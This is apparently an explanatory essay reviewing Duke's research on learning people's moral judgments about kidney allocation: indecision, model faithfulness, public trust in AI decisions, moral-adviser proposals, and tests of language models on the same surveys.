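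The researchers examined 20 transcripts of earlier interviews about kidney decisions to see whether people had difficulty deciding. They found at least one sign of indecision in 18 of them, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard. They also counted hedging as a sign, but this is weak evidence because people often hedge even when they know what they think.

In simulations, forcing undecided people to choose did little harm on average but could do much more in particular cases. When simulated people broke ties in favor of whoever most resembled them, the program lost 2.6 percent of the available value in a typical decision and 39 percent in the worst case.

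Letting people report indecision also made learning faster, because it showed the program when two options were close. With a moderate amount of indecision, the average loss after 25 questions was 0.03 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for forced answers under ideal conditions. Separating conflict from indifference added almost nothing. The simulated people reported indecision accurately, but a real participant may choose the coin flip to save effort. McElfresh and colleagues' results also suggest that some people flip the coin when the options are not close, which would mislead a program that assumed they were.

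### Noise, second thoughts or no settled view?

If a person's answers vary randomly around a settled view, researchers can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. For someone who gives her usual answer 86 percent of the time, the majority of three independent answers will match it about 95 percent of the time, and the majority of five about 98 percent. Repetition helps much less if she only slightly favors one answer. If she gives it 55 percent of the time, the majority of five will match it only about 59 percent of the time.

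Noise is a smaller problem for a kidney exchange that combines hundreds of people's answers than for a personal adviser that learns from only one person.

If people are changing their minds, averaging their answers is a mistake, because it mixes views they have abandoned with views they now hold. A system should then give more weight to recent answers, ask what changed, and repeat the survey from time to time. Rehren's results count against changes of mind as the explanation when answers shift over a week or so. The average agreement between kidney sessions can't show whether people changed their minds, because it doesn't distinguish a steady move toward a new view from going back and forth. Real changes of mind are much more likely over several years.

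The third possibility is that a person has no settled preference about some cases and makes up an answer when someone asks. More data would then give a precise estimate of how she responds to a survey, but the program would have no underlying view to discover. In such cases, the program should report that the case is too close to call and leave the decision to a person or a lottery.

The evidence fits a mixture of the first and third explanations. People are almost perfectly consistent when one patient has a much stronger claim, so they have some settled views. In harder cases, many would rather not choose, but they still tend to lean one way when they have to. A study that repeated the same cases over several weeks and offered a coin flip could distinguish people who consistently want a lottery from people who waver between patients. The stability studies did not offer a coin flip, and the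 indecision studies did not bring participants back.

The explanation matters to patients too. An indifferent participant can pick different patients on different days without being inconsistent, but Boerstler and colleagues note that the patients care about the result. If a program turns her answer on one day into a fixed ranking, the same kind of patient will lose every tie, whereas a coin flip would give both patients an equal chance.

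## Do the learned models reason the way people do?

Even when a person's answers are consistent, a program can predict them without deciding the way she does. Suppose a doctor favors patients with young children, and most such patients in her hospital's records are between 30 and 45. A program that favors this age group would predict most of her choices. But it would predict the wrong choice when a childless 38-year-old and a 60-year-old raising a young grandchild need the same kidney. If the program gave age as its reason, she would reject that reason even when she agreed with the choice.

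Conitzer and colleagues asked for an interpretable program so that people could see how it reached its answers. But that process may not resemble anyone's reasoning. One participant said "They don't think like me" about AI systems in the interviews that Keswani and colleagues published in 2025.

### Twenty interviews about kidneys

Between January and July 2024, the researchers interviewed 20 Americans online, recruited through Prolific and paid at least $20 each. The interviewees imagined joining a hospital committee as community members to design new rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which features should count and then chose between patients in three pairs, explaining their reasons as they went.

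Each patient had six features: years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and serious crimes. The first pair was tailored to each interviewee, with a trade-off between two features they had called relevant and the other four kept equal. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from the hard cases in the stability studies. Fourteen people chose patient A in one of these shared pairs and twelve in the other.

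Half of the interviewees used thresholds or otherwise transformed the numbers. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One of them explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent. Four counted waiting time only when it reached five to ten years, because they had been told at the start that patients on dialysis live that long on average. Seven dismissed small differences. One, for example, ignored a two-year difference in waiting time and based the decision on a five-year difference in years of life gained.

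When the remaining features conflicted, eight people let a single important feature decide. Four others gave the patients points. One of them counted three advantages for patient A (dependents, years of life and a normal weight) and two for patient B (working hours and waiting time), chose A, and said that dependents and years of life also mattered more.

A feature's importance could depend on the rest of the case. Two people thought child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight for one pair of patients because they were more similar in other respects.

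People also gave weight to the same feature for different reasons. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some as a measure of suffering on dialysis, and some thought that whoever had waited longest should go first. A program could learn the same weight for all of them. But if a new treatment made dialysis safe and painless, only the last group would have a reason to keep that weight.

Interviewees sometimes added details of their own. One imagined that a patient's dependent was a child, so ten more years would be "the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult". A program trained on this choice would receive only the numbers 1 and 10.

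While explaining their views, four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One had said working hours should be irrelevant, but later used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six people expressed uncertainty about their judgments, some because they wanted more information. Asking people for reasons can therefore change the views researchers are trying to record. This is a problem for predicting quick survey answers, but it may help researchers learn what people think after reflection.

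### Do people add up weights?

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, so each extra dependent adds the same amount to a patient's score, no matter how many she already has or what her other features are. Many of the interviewees described reasoning differently, such as by using thresholds. The original kidney survey could not have detected thresholds because it gave each feature only two values, and a straight line fits any two points.

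The interviews also give some support to linear models. At the end, the researchers described five ways of deciding, and most people said weighting the features and comparing the totals was closest to their own. If-then rules with cut-offs came next, ahead of gut feeling, avoiding regret and seeking satisfaction. But the interviewees could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Keswani and colleagues put more trust in the reasons people gave while choosing, partly because many interviewees confused their own method with the policy they would recommend. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, since a person can apply a threshold to each feature and then add up the results. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence against the assumption that each feature has a linear effect than against the assumption that people add the effects together.

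All of this relies on people knowing how they decide. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't, and that they make up plausible explanations afterward. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, with nine features per option. They then reported how much each feature had mattered and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts.

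The weights people reported matched those the researchers inferred from their choices quite well, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Outside observers who had seen all of a person's choices were less accurate, which suggests that people were not just guessing from their own behavior. People knew less about their use of shortcuts, where the standardized slope linking reported to inferred use was only 0.22 to 0.27, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for the weights.

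Only 40 percent of participants fitted the model that weighs every feature and adds up the results, which supports the Duke team's doubts about linear models. It also suggests that the interviewees' accounts of what mattered to them are more reliable than their accounts of how they combined those factors. But the evidence concerns homes and films, and people may be more tempted to tidy up their explanations when the subject is who gets a kidney.

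### Edit the features, then compare the patients

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cyrus Cousins, Keswani and others in the Duke program developed a model that allows for such rules. It works in two steps. First, an editing rule for each feature turns its value into points, and the program learns these rules separately for each person. A rule can ignore a feature, apply a threshold, or give less and less credit for each further year of life. Second, the program adds up each patient's points and compares the totals. In its main probabilistic version, the chance of choosing patient A is

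1 / (1 + e^−(A's total − B's total)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with e^(total) as each patient's score.

Suppose a participant gives 2 points to any patient with dependents, regardless of how many. The table shows how often she would choose the patient with more dependents if the two were otherwise alike. It also shows the predictions of the linear model that best fits her choices when the three comparisons are equally common. That model gives about 0.9 points per dependent.

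| Dependents | Her choices | Linear model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 against 0 | 88% | 71% |
| 2 against 1 | 50% | 71% |
| 2 against 0 | 88% | 86% |

The linear model gets two of the probabilities badly wrong, but an accuracy test would not reveal this because it counts only how often a model correctly predicts her choice. Both models predict that she will choose a patient with dependents over one without. When both patients have dependents, she chooses at random, so any prediction is right half the time.

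The models differ when features conflict. Suppose both also give 0.6 points for each decade of life gained. One patient has two dependents and would gain one decade, while the other has one dependent and would gain two. The participant would choose the longer-lived patient 65 percent of the time, but the linear model favors the one with two dependents. The error grows outside the range of the survey. The linear model gives more weight to having four dependents instead of one than to four extra decades of life, though the participant gives no weight to the additional dependents.

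### What the model assumes

The researchers derive the two-step form from five axioms, or basic assumptions about how a person compares options:

1. The order of presentation does not matter. If she chooses A over B 70 percent of the time, she chooses B over A 30 percent of the time.
2. Comparisons link up. Her chance of choosing A over C follows from her chances of choosing A over B and B over C. In the Bradley-Terry model, for instance, odds of 2 to 1 and 3 to 1 combine to make 6 to 1.
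3. Every strength of preference is possible. For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there could be another patient over whom she would choose the first with that probability.
4. Features count separately. The effect of changing two features follows from the effects of changing each one alone.
5. Features count separately except for some that set the context. Years of life gained might matter only if a patient has no dependents, for example.

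The first three axioms imply that each patient has a single score and that only the difference between scores matters. Adding the fourth makes the score a sum of separate points for each feature. Replacing the fourth with the weaker fifth lets the points for one feature depend on another feature. If the points must also change linearly with each feature's value, the formula above becomes logistic regression, the standard linear method for predicting a choice between two options.

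These assumptions are weaker than those of classical choice theory, but they still exclude some of the rules interviewees described. Suppose someone ignores any gap in waiting time of less than three years and otherwise favors the longer wait. She is indifferent between waits of one and three years, and between three and five. By the second axiom, she should also be indifferent between one and five, but she would choose the patient who has waited five. The two-step model can represent a threshold that applies to each patient separately, but not one that applies to the gap between two patients.

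Counting the features in a patient's favor causes a similar problem.

| Patient | Dependents | Years of life gained | Years waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 15 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 6 |

A is ahead of B on two features, B is ahead of C on two, and C is ahead of A on two. This is the same kind of cycle as in majority voting, with features in place of voters, and no set of scores can reproduce it.

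The researchers say the axioms describe an ideal process that a person would want to follow, and acknowledge that people depart from it. They leave open whether an AI system should copy the ideal process or the one people actually use. That is a reasonable position for a moral adviser, but it is in tension with a claim to be faithful to how people think.

### How well did it predict?

The researchers tested the model on the choices from the stability studies, excluding the repeated cases. The remaining data covered 15 people in the first study and 40 in the second, with an average of more than 300 answers each. For each person, they trained the model on 70 percent of the answers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 20 times with different splits. They also created five simulated deciders that followed rules taken from the interviews.

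| Method | Study One | Study Two | Simulated deciders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-step model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The two-step model is hardly more accurate than logistic regression at predicting real people's choices. In the second study, the gain was about one extra correct prediction in 100, far less than the variation between participants. The model does give a more detailed account of each person's choices, in a form people can read.

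The model's gain was larger on the simulated deciders partly because the researchers gave them the kinds of rules it was built to represent. These tests are still useful because the right answer is known. One decider gave a point each for the longer gain in life, having dependents and waiting more than six years, with random noise added. The model recovered both thresholds, which would be hard to see in the straight lines of logistic regression. It beat logistic regression and a neural network for four of the five deciders. The exception was the decider who counted the features in each patient's favor, perhaps because scores cannot fully capture that rule.

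The researchers' main example of a real person is P4, a participant in the first stability study. In P4's model, dependents and drinking matter most and past crimes hardly matter. A first dependent counts for much more than a second, and extra decades of life count only if the patient has no dependents. Logistic regression showed only which features mattered most and that crimes were nearly irrelevant.

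This description is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The model predicted 78 percent of P4's choices, compared with 76 percent for logistic regression and 70 percent for a decision tree. P4 was harder to predict than most people, and the model's two-point lead over logistic regression is smaller than the variation between test runs. Patients in that study had zero, one or two dependents, so the data fit either a true threshold or a gradual decline in the importance of each further dependent. The program also had to choose one context feature for every real participant, so the one it chose for P4 is weak evidence unless its effect is large. Nobody reports asking P4 whether the description was right.

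### Same choices, different reasoning

Even perfect predictions would not show how P4 decides. Suppose patients have three yes-or-no features, and one person gives them 4, 2 and 1 points. Another person looks at the most important feature and moves to the next only if the patients are tied on it. The two people will always choose the same patient, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. Choices between such patients therefore cannot show which process a person uses, and a readable model fitted to one person's choices could describe the other's reasoning.

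Other kinds of evidence might help. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest hiding the facts about each patient until the participant opens them, and recording which she opens first. Researchers could also track her eye movements, ask her to think aloud, or change only the features she says she relies on and see whether her choices change as they should. If several methods give consistent results, there is better reason to believe the description of her reasoning. The kidney models have not yet been tested in these ways.

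The paper also defends the goal itself, arguing that many people prefer to delegate to a machine that reasons as they would with enough time and information, and that some may trust no other kind to act for them when the stakes are high. The researchers surveyed 150 Americans, who were told to assume that all the systems were equally accurate. About 87 percent could imagine preferring one with humanlike reasoning. Clear majorities preferred it for 5 of 16 uses, including moral advice and medical allocation. However, the survey described this system as reasoning like "a thoughtful, informed person" and one of the alternatives as possibly "unfamiliar or foreign", which probably made the humanlike one more attractive.

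It is unclear how closely a model's reasoning must match a person's. Keswani and colleagues cite research on military medics, who were willing to leave decisions to a colleague with a somewhat different tolerance for personal risk. Medics who ignored group membership were often unwilling to rely on a colleague who favored patients from their own group. So a rough match may be enough for some features, while others may have to be excluded.

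A critic can reply that a machine is most useful when it reasons differently from people, because it may then catch mistakes they miss. An exact copy of someone's reasoning would miss the same mistakes, and the Duke program had promised to help people correct their moral judgments. Keswani and colleagues want the system to follow reasoning that the person endorses, not just the patterns in her choices. Their example is a manager who says she values educational diversity but keeps hiring graduates of elite universities. They suggest showing her the conflict and asking whether to change the model or the decision. This could help her notice a bias, but whether the model matches her actual reasoning then matters less than whether she endorses that reasoning.

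### Has learning revealed new moral principles?

One hope in the framework paper was that machine learning would find general moral principles that people had not noticed. So far the program has found rules that particular people may be using to choose between kidney patients. Psychologists already knew the general types of rule, such as thresholds and deciding by one prominent feature. None of these studies reports a principle that many people had followed without realizing it and accepted once they saw it.

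The researchers chose the four or five features, so the program cannot identify any that they left out. They also required the points for each feature to move in only one direction as its value rises, which rules out a preference for a middle value.

Showing people their own models, which the researchers recommend as future work, would be a more promising way to look for principles. A threshold on the number of dependents, for instance, could be a principle or a shortcut. The interviewee who thought the suffering would be enormous whether there was one child or two had a moral reason for it. Someone else may stop counting at one because it makes a hard decision easier. The program would learn the same curve from both, but the second person may be dismayed to learn that she would give four children no more weight than one.

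## Do people want a machine to make or check their moral decisions?

A model of someone's moral judgment could make decisions for her or warn her when she seems to be making a mistake. The Duke program had both uses in mind. Its kidney algorithm broke ties on its own, and the last of its 2015 promises was to help people notice bias or oversights in their moral judgments. Even an accurate model would be of little use for either purpose if people refused to accept it or accepted it too easily.

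### When should a computer decide?

In *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (2018), Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues gave 18 scenarios to three groups of Mechanical Turk workers (98, 98 and 100 people). The decisions included sentencing criminals, investigating possible bribery, prescribing medicine, choosing advertisements, setting a car's distance from the one ahead, and running a kidney exchange. Participants used a seven-point scale, from "definitely computers" to "definitely humans", to say who should make each decision.

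The published results show only that participants tended to favor computers for advertisements and following distances, and that the average answer for kidney exchange was near the midpoint. They do not include the share of people who preferred a computer in each scenario.

People's preferences were related to how good they thought computers and humans were at complicated tasks, and to how much they had heard about or experienced computers making the decision in question. In the second of the three groups, people more familiar with computers in a given role were more likely to prefer them for it in 16 of the 18 scenarios, compared with only 7 in the third group. Age, personality traits and political views did not consistently predict preferences across the three groups.

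To find out whether reading about kidney exchange changes people's minds, the researchers asked 177 new participants about six scenarios, had them read a short article on kidney exchange, and asked again. Every version of the article mentioned that either computers or humans could run an exchange. Some versions added that computers already ran some exchanges, some that computers were believed to have higher success rates, and some both. On kidney exchange, participants moved an average of about half a point toward computers on a five-point scale. Their other answers moved by about 0.2 points or less, so being asked twice does not explain the change.

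The version with neither extra sentence seemed to work better than the versions with one. The difference may be due to chance, since only about 44 people read each version. The study also had no group that read about kidney exchange without any mention of computers, so some people may have changed their answers because they learned how complicated the matching is.

In another experiment, 154 people read the basic article and then imagined a trusted authority telling them that exchanges already used computers. One group imagined only this and moved 0.78 points toward computers. The other group also imagined the authority saying that there was not yet enough data to tell whether computers did better than humans, and moved 0.29 points toward humans. Participants apparently took the use of computers as a sign that computers worked well, unless they were told that the data was lacking.

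### More AI, but not much more trust

Kramer and colleagues suggested that people might come to accept computers in more important roles simply by seeing them in those roles more often. AI use has become much more common since then. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the share of US adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 percent in November 2024 to 72 percent in its latest survey, but Americans still preferred humans to make consequential decisions. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI had cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

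These results are evidence against the idea that exposure to AI in general leads to acceptance. They are a weaker test of the Duke finding because it concerned exposure to computers making a particular kind of decision. Using a chatbot to write emails, for example, doesn't teach someone how well a computer allocates kidneys.

Most US adults don't trust AI to make ethical decisions. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 US adults, 23 percent trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to do so, while 64 percent trusted it not much or not at all. Twice as many, 47 percent, trusted it to provide accurate information. Most also want humans to control lethal force. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79 percent of 1,976 US adults wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of it. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 57 percent opposed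 ever letting AI weapons decide on their own to kill someone, and 29 percent were in favor.

The kidney interviews give some of the reasons behind such answers. Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. Several suggested that AI could filter patients by criteria experts had already set. Others hoped it would be more impartial than they were, including some who worried that being parents made them favor patients with children. One liked the idea that "the computer can do the cold math" because they could then follow its answer without guilt. Others worried about errors, bias against marginalized groups, and a lack of empathy. The interviewees knew the study was about how AI might help, and they had signed up for an online interview, so they may have been more favorable to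 AI than the general public.

Six of them said that a human should make the final decision. In the 2018 surveys, however, telling participants that humans could override the computer made no clear difference. Perhaps people want a human to decide, and knowing that one could step in does not reassure them much.

People seem somewhat more willing to let AI check moral behavior than to let it make moral decisions. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with 302 participants. About half considered a system that made moral decisions, and the rest considered one that checked whether people complied with moral standards. The average preference for AI was 34.5 for deciding and 46.9 for checking. People who considered the checking role were more likely to mention that AI has no ulterior motives (35 percent versus 18 percent) and less likely to mention that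 every moral situation is unique (33 percent versus 52 percent).

That is encouraging for a moral adviser, but a compliance system holds people to existing standards, while the Duke adviser would question a surgeon's judgment where people disagree about the standard.

### A random verdict on your values

An adviser should change people's answers only when it has found a real mistake. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would follow an AI even when it hadn't found one. They told participants what an AI had supposedly learned about their values, but there was no AI, and the researchers had assigned the statements at random. They told participants this at the end.

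Participants chose between pairs of 40-year-old kidney patients. In each pair, one patient had a longer life expectancy and the other had more dependent children. In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices, read that they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependents, and then made the same ten choices in a new order. Their answers hardly changed. The researchers suspected that people had already settled on a rule, which was easy because one patient was the same every time.

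In the next two experiments, with 322 and 369 people, participants read the statement before they made any choices. They first answered questions about other patient features, so that the AI would seem to have something to analyze. Each statement now described the participant as caring more about one feature than the other, and in the last experiment some statements came from a test by "expert psychologists" instead of the AI. The table shows how often people then chose the patient with the longer life expectancy.

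| Statement about the participant | Second experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI: cares more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| AI: cares more about dependents | 40% | 42% |
| Psychologists: cares more about life expectancy | not tested | 60% |
| Psychologists: cares more about dependents | not tested | 42% |

The AI's statement about life expectancy raised the share by 11 points (about two choices out of 20) in the second experiment and by 5 points in the third. Neither increase was statistically significant. The two groups that read no statement also differed from each other by 5 points. The statements about dependents had no clear effect, whichever source they came from.

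The one strong result was the 20-point increase when the statement about life expectancy was attributed to psychologists. People may trust psychologists more than AI on this subject, or they may have responded to the word "expert", which the researchers did not use for the AI.

The second experiment also included groups who had to say immediately whether they agreed with the AI. Among people told that they cared more about dependents, the 46 who agreed later chose the patient expected to live longer 34 percent of the time, and the 21 who disagreed chose that patient 81 percent of the time. The people who disagreed presumably already cared about life expectancy, so the difference may not be a backlash against the AI.

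So the study is weak evidence that people follow a random AI, but good evidence that they will follow a random statement from a source they respect. Developers of a moral adviser would want it to become such a source. They could also miss its influence on users. Suppose an adviser wrongly tells a user that she cares most about life expectancy, and she starts to choose accordingly. If the developers then retrain it on her new choices, its description of her will be accurate and will appear to have been accurate from the start.

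Earlier research supports this worry. Chan and colleagues cite the Barnum effect, in which people accept vague descriptions of their personality as true regardless of accuracy. They also cite a study in which people revised their political opinions after seeing a false summary of answers they had just given. Developers could test for this by giving some users random advice, as the Duke researchers did. If users followed the random advice as readily as the real advice, the tool would be persuading them without correcting their mistakes.

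An AI that gives reasons may influence people more than one that gives only a one-sentence verdict. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants said an AI's arguments had affected their moral decisions. One had considered an act categorically wrong until the AI argued that the situation was ambiguous and that saving five people could be right. People in another group, whose AI gave no such reasoning, called its decisions tyrannical and ruthless, and wondered whether it was undertrained. An adviser should be able to change someone's mind with a good argument, but people would describe the influence of a persuasive bad argument in the same way.

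People may also judge a warning by how they feel about AI. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore (2025) asked 804 people about cases where an AI had detected statistical patterns that might indicate human prejudice. Their trust in the AI and their willingness to act on its verdict depended on how positively they felt about AI in general. If real users behave this way, those who are enthusiastic about AI may accept mistaken warnings, and skeptics may ignore correct ones.

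### Advice from a better-informed self

The program's three leaders describe their plan for an adviser in the 2024 book *Moral AI and How We Get There*. According to Ethics Unwrapped's summary, they combine the top-down and bottom-up approaches, using kidney allocation as their main case. The system should predict what people would say if they were informed and unbiased, as in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's ideal observer proposal.

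Szczęch (2025), in *Sztuczna Inteligencja*, a Polish review of the book, describes the book's method of correcting for ignorance. Researchers survey people about transplants, find out what they know, supply the missing facts and survey them again. Suppose participants at first count a past cancer as 2 points against a patient, but only 1 point once they understand the prognosis. The system can then use 1 point to predict an informed judgment. The book calls the general method "artificial improved democracy". It is democratic because it starts from surveys of the public, and improved because it corrects for common errors.

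Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had used the same name in 2021, and they described a case where such advice might help. A transplant surgeon told them he was woken at 3 a.m. because a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose a recipient. He was groggy, had no time to read patients' charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. A model trained on hundreds of his earlier judgments and corrected for errors would let him compare his choice with the one he would probably make in better conditions. He could be more confident if the two matched, and would have reason to think again or ask for help if they didn't.

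Suppose the surgeon must choose between two patients. His sleepy choice matches his rested, informed judgment 70 percent of the time, and the model's choice matches it 85 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a choice they agree on is right by that standard about 93 percent of the time. When they disagree, his own choice is right only about 29 percent of the time. Agreement doesn't help rule out prejudices he also has when rested, unless the researchers have managed to remove them from the model.

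Schaich Borg proposes that users control the model. Her slides for *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence* describe a "moral GPS", still in development, that people would train and correct when they were calm and had time to think. It would later flag decisions that conflicted with the model they had said they wanted to use. The team had been applying the approach to kidney allocation and was extending it to other scarce medical resources, job applications and promotions.

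She expects users to become clearer about their own values in the process, and one slide shows a user saying "I didn't know I thought that!" This could be real insight, but someone might react the same way to one of the random statements in the 2020 experiment, so a developer would need to check which it was.

### Lost skills, deference and disputed biases

Critics of moral AI fear that people who depend on it will become worse at making moral judgments, and will find its mistakes hard to detect. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that these dangers are overblown, can be minimized, and matter less than the mistakes the system would prevent. They compare the system to a GPS that drivers trust even when it contradicts their instincts.

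They offer no evidence that the dangers are small, and the comparison with GPS overlooks that moral mistakes can be harder to detect. A driver who follows bad directions ends up in the wrong place and learns not to trust them, but a surgeon who gives a kidney to the wrong patient may never find out, because the outcome does not show who ought to have had it. Training their own models, as Schaich Borg suggests, would at least give users some practice in moral reasoning.

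Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they do not want to replace doctors, at least in the foreseeable future, and that "the doctor still has to decide". In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu defend a similar system that would be impartial and consistent but take account of the user's own principles. They argue that it would enhance the user's moral autonomy.

This is plausible when there is time to reflect, but at 3 a.m. there may be no ethics committee to consult. If the surgeon believed the numbers above, he would have good reason to follow the model whenever they disagreed, since it would be right more than twice as often as he was. Consulting an adviser becomes more like letting it decide as the adviser gets better.

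The hardest objection is about who decides what counts as bias. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg answer that people already agree about much of this. In preliminary surveys, a large majority wanted to keep race, religion, wealth and several other personal characteristics out of decisions about who gets a kidney.

But the participants disagreed about mental health, criminal records and dependents. A mother who gives extra weight to patients with children might be favoring people like herself, or she might understand better than others what a child loses when a parent dies. Whoever builds the system has to decide whether to remove this preference as a bias or keep it as a principle. If she trains the system herself, she makes that decision, but the system will not warn her about biases she does not recognize.

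A person can fail by her own standards, for instance by forgetting a fact she considers important, so Szczęch goes too far in objecting that ranking idealized judgments above ordinary ones tacitly assumes one true ethics. Szczęch's stronger point is that the way researchers supply information can affect the answers. A leaflet that emphasizes how many patients survive a cancer could lead to a different "informed" judgment than an equally accurate one that emphasizes how many relapse, and someone has to choose which to use.

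### Conitzer's doubts

Conitzer was more cautious about the project in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, a short paper for a workshop in August 2023. He writes that moral reasoning still has no broadly accepted, precise mathematical framework, and that we seem unlikely to find one soon. The main aim of the 2017 paper had been to supply such a framework. He now considers learning from human decisions perhaps the most promising approach, though human moral judgment is "surely not perfect".

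He lists seven reasons why AI may end up making moral decisions anyway, without claiming that any of them justifies it. Three are the speed, scale and complexity the team had already discussed. The other four are that AI may be cheaper, predict consequences better, follow a fixed policy that people can audit, and be more reliable than a person who is tired, drunk or personally involved. He imagines a program that blocks unwise emails late at night. A user who has been drinking tries to warn a friend about a man she has just met. The program has to weigh the user's likely regret in the morning against the chance that the friend is in danger.

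For each reason, Conitzer asks whether human review could limit the harm. Review works fairly well for large numbers of small decisions, because people can check a sample. It fails when a decision has to be immediate, and he sees no inherent limit on how bad the consequences could then be. It also works poorly when an AI chooses a medical treatment for reasons it cannot explain to doctors. If the point of using AI is to prevent favoritism or bribery, letting officials overrule it brings the problem back, so he suggests requiring a supermajority to overrule it.

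Kidney exchange seems to be an easier case, since a program could propose several sets of swaps and leave the moral choice to a committee. The program would still have to leave out most of the possible sets, because there are usually far too many for a committee to consider. Conitzer points out that if it does this without any moral reasoning, the committee may not see even one good option.

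## Have language models overtaken the program's design?

In their 2017 framework paper, Conitzer and colleagues assumed that computers could not learn moral judgment from ordinary descriptions of dilemmas, so someone would first have to turn each dilemma into a game tree or a list of features. This assumption no longer holds. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from enormous amounts of text and can respond to almost any situation a person describes.

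In her slides on the "moral GPS", Schaich Borg mentions Delphi, a 2021 program that answered ethical questions. Human raters found its answers acceptable 92 percent of the time. Researchers now give language models whole posts from a Reddit forum where people describe their quarrels and ask who was in the wrong, without anyone having to code the posts first.

So the original reason for coding dilemmas by hand no longer applies. There may be other reasons to do it, and the Duke program's kidney surveys offer a way to compare the two approaches.

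### Nine models take the kidney surveys

John Dickerson, a co-author of the original kidney papers who now works at Mozilla AI, made the comparison with three researchers at Pennsylvania State University. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), first posted in 2025 and later revised, they put questions from three Duke surveys to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. All nine date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not apply to current models.

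The researchers began with 14 pairs of patients from the indecision study, who differed in age, drinking or number of dependents. Each model answered the whole series 60 times. Like most people, the models favored younger patients and lighter drinkers when nothing else differed. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models favored a patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually favored the one with fewer.

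The models also varied much less than people did. About 17 percent of human answers went to the less popular patient in a pair, compared with 6 percent or less of each model's answers. This compares one program with many people, and a single person answering easy questions 60 times would probably be very consistent too. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult the same model repeatedly, so it matters whether its answers vary in the same way as people's opinions. That is a fair point, but it also applies to the original Duke algorithm, which broke every direct tie in favor of the higher-ranked kind of patient.

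Each model then took the original 28-pair survey 30 times. All the models agreed with people on which two kinds of patient ranked highest and which two ranked lowest. For the kinds in between, many models gave more weight to drinking than to age, while people had given more weight to age.

Both DeepSeek models always chose a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old. The researchers call this stubborn and contrast it with people's willingness to choose an older patient if the younger one drinks heavily and has had cancer. But a narrow majority of the original participants chose the younger patient even when only that patient had these problems. The models therefore gave the majority's answer for every pair of a young and an old patient, though their answers did not reflect how closely people had divided.

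The last set of questions came from the study of response stability. The models agreed with people when one patient had a much stronger claim, but in several of the controversial cases most models chose the patient most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and to working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. Some of the human majorities were very small, such as the 52.9 percent in the case shown earlier. Choosing the other patient in such a close case is hardly a mistake, but a model that does so nearly every time doesn't reflect how divided people are.

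The models almost never flipped a coin when given the option, although people had chosen to do so in 30 percent of their answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped more often than the other models, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. Unlike a system limited to a fixed list of features, a chatbot could in principle ask for a missing fact, but these models rarely indicated that they needed one.

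### Training the models on people's answers

These models had received no special training on kidney decisions, so Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller ones, that is, continued the models' training on a narrow set of examples. They left the original models unchanged and trained only a small set of added numbers, which takes less computation. The data came from 132 people who had each made 40 decisions. The researchers trained the models on each person's first 30 decisions, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the other 10.

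The table shows the percentage of answers that each program predicted correctly. It includes a decision tree and a small neural network that learned only from the kidney data.

| Program | Two options: before | Two options: after | With a coin flip: before | With a coin flip: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
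| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6 | – | 66.6 |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

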